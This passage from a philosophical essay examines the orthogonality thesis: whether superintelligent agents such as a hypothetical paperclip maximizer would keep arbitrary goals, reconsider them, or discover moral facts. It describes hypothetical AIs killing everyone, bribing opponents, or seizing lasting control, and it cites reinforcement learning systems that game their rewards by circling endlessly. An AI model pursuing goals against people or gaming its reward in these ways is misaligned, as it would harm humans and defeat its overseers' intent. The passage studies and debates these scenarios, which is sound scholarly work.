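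The claim that the standards of agency are empty and the claim that a paperclip agent could exist could each be true without the other. If Korsgaard's derivation succeeded, every agent would have decisive reason to respect other people, but a paperclip agent might still exist that ignored this reason and was very good at pursuing its goal. Bostrom similarly argues that even if objective moral facts motivate anyone who fully understands them, a machine could be superb at planning and lack whatever it takes to understand them fully. And if every standard of agency is empty, paperclip agents might still be impossible, because the only way to become intelligent might be to grow up caring about other things.

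A derivation would refute the orthogonality thesis only if it showed that nothing could plan well without having the derived aim. Most constitutivists claim less, because they want to allow for agents who act badly.

The emptiness objection removes one argument against the thesis. That argument holds that acting commits every agent to respecting others, and that a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice this commitment and live up to it. If the standards of agency are empty, there is no such commitment. Other arguments remain, so the thesis could still be false.

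Neither claim establishes which goals intelligent machines are likely to have. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers move too easily from the possibility of a bad goal to its probability, and finds the same ambiguity in Armstrong's paper. A keyboard can produce any string of letters, but people mostly type words. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis more carefully, as the claim that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it has any particular final goal, such as human welfare. This justifies some worry, but it doesn't establish how probable a bad goal is.

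### Would an intelligent agent reconsider?

People sometimes change their final goals. A man who has spent twenty years getting rich may conclude that it wasn't worth it. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) ask why a superintelligent machine couldn't do the same. They distinguish *instrumental* intelligence, which finds means to given goals, from *general* intelligence, which can also step back and ask what matters. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

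Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental intelligence can serve any goal. But the machine in the usual frightening story can think beyond the game of Go, since it sees that it could win by robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or by killing everyone. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to suppose that the machine would consider these options but not whether some things matter more than winning at Go.

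Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine can ask this question but needs some criterion to answer it. Like Bostrom, he thinks that a paperclip maximizer would judge any new goal by its old one, and so would almost always keep the old one. One exception is if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the maximizer changed its goal, and offered to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ of them if it did. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, similarly argues that a machine may be able to revise its goals but have no motive to do so.

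Häggström assumes in his reply that an agent can judge its goal only by that same goal, which is roughly what Müller and Cannon deny. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the maximizer couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström answered that paperclips would then never have been its real goal. By that reasoning, the man who gave up trying to get rich must have wanted something else all along, and nobody ever changes a final goal. Häggström admits that his answer is somewhat circular.

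If agency itself came with a standard that counted against making paperclips, the agent could judge its goal by a criterion that didn't depend on that goal. The nine standards in the table that it meets provide no such criterion, and it could reflect on the other five indefinitely without finding a reason to accept their extra premises. So Müller and Cannon are right that a general intelligence could question its goal, but they haven't shown that it would find an answer.

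### Could it discover moral facts?

The answer could still come from moral facts that don't depend on agency. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if there are objective moral values, a future machine that is a genuine moral agent will adopt them whether or not its designers want it to.

Häggström points out that a sufficiently intelligent agent would be sure to act morally only if objective moral truths exist, the agent can learn them, and knowing them makes it act on them. He doubts that all three assumptions are true, but concedes that most of his argument would fail if they were. Even then, we might not be safe, because the moral truth might be that a universe full of something happier should replace us.

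In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, which is the first assumption. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, which links moral judgement to motivation. Many internalists think the link holds only for people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and the paperclip agent might be neither.

Dung's more important point is that even the strictest internalism wouldn't restrain the agent. An *amoralist* can write excellent ethics papers and give good advice but feels no inclination to follow it. Strict internalists allow that there could be such people, but say that an amoralist who calls killing wrong isn't making a genuine moral judgement. They would say the same of the paperclip agent if it called killing wrong and then killed its supplier. This is a claim about how to describe the agent, and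 it gives us no reason to expect the agent to behave differently.

Dung seems right that no definition of moral judgement can make an agent behave well. But some realists make a stronger claim, that fully understanding why suffering is bad would change what anyone wanted, as seeing a snake changes what a walker wants to do next. If they are right, the agent could predict everything that moral philosophers say and still not fully understand why suffering is bad. But this extra understanding would have to affect something besides the agent's motives. Otherwise, saying that the agent lacks it just means that the agent isn't moved.

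### Does learning bring values with it?

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, offers the kind of evidence about minds that would help here. He suggests that people learn to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation much as they learn to respond to evidence, and that each ability may need the other to develop fully. Psychopaths, contrary to their popular image, often have serious problems with attention and impulse control. They are also bad at foreseeing harm, even to themselves.

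Railton accepts that some manipulative people are clever and successful, but he replies that they exploit communities of inquiry that other people built, and that building one without trust is much harder. For example, self-driving cars would learn to drive safely much faster if they shared their data than if each used what it learned to get ahead of the others.

Railton's argument is a better challenge to the paperclip agent than most, because it explains how a lack of concern for others might make an agent less capable. But the psychopathy evidence comes from human brains, in which one disorder may cause both the lack of concern and the reduced capability. The cars need reliable data from each other, but they don't need to care about each other. A community of paperclip agents could share everything it learned, since its members want the same thing. The argument may show that intelligent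 machines will usually have to cooperate with someone, but it leaves open whether they will care about people outside the group.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs in order to survive and flourish. This suggests that evolved minds can't be indifferent to everything. But they may still be indifferent to the creatures they harm, since wasps also learn what they need and still kill caterpillars.

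An essay from April 2026, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, accepts that a highly intelligent paperclip maximizer is possible but argues that one is unlikely to last. As the agent's picture of the physical world changed, it would have to keep working out what counts as a paperclip. Rivals that wanted to become more intelligent would not have this burden and would tend to win. The essay doesn't predict that the winners would be kind. It also admits that a paperclip agent might defeat all its rivals early and prevent new ones from arising, though it says that staying in control would be hard. A paperclip agent can also value intelligence as a means, so the argument depends on how much reinterpreting its goal would handicap it, which nobody has measured.

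Current AI systems provide another kind of evidence. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) tests models on dilemmas from science fiction and presents its results as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis. It suggests that common sense comes naturally with general intelligence, which makes the paperclip scenario unlikely. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites the moral understanding of language models as a reason to doubt that advanced systems would misread our instructions so crudely.

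These findings make one version of the story less plausible, the one in which a machine kills everyone because it took an order too literally. They don't show that intelligence produced the good behaviour. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, agree that the more capable models now in use tend to be closer to human moral intuitions, but attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. They say that capable models without that training don't match those intuitions as closely.

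Dung gives examples of the opposite kind from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize a reward. Developers can choose almost any reward, and some game-playing systems have learned to circle endlessly because doing so collected points. He thinks this supports the independence of goals and ability, at least for systems trained this way. But he leaves open whether training on an arbitrary reward could also produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need.
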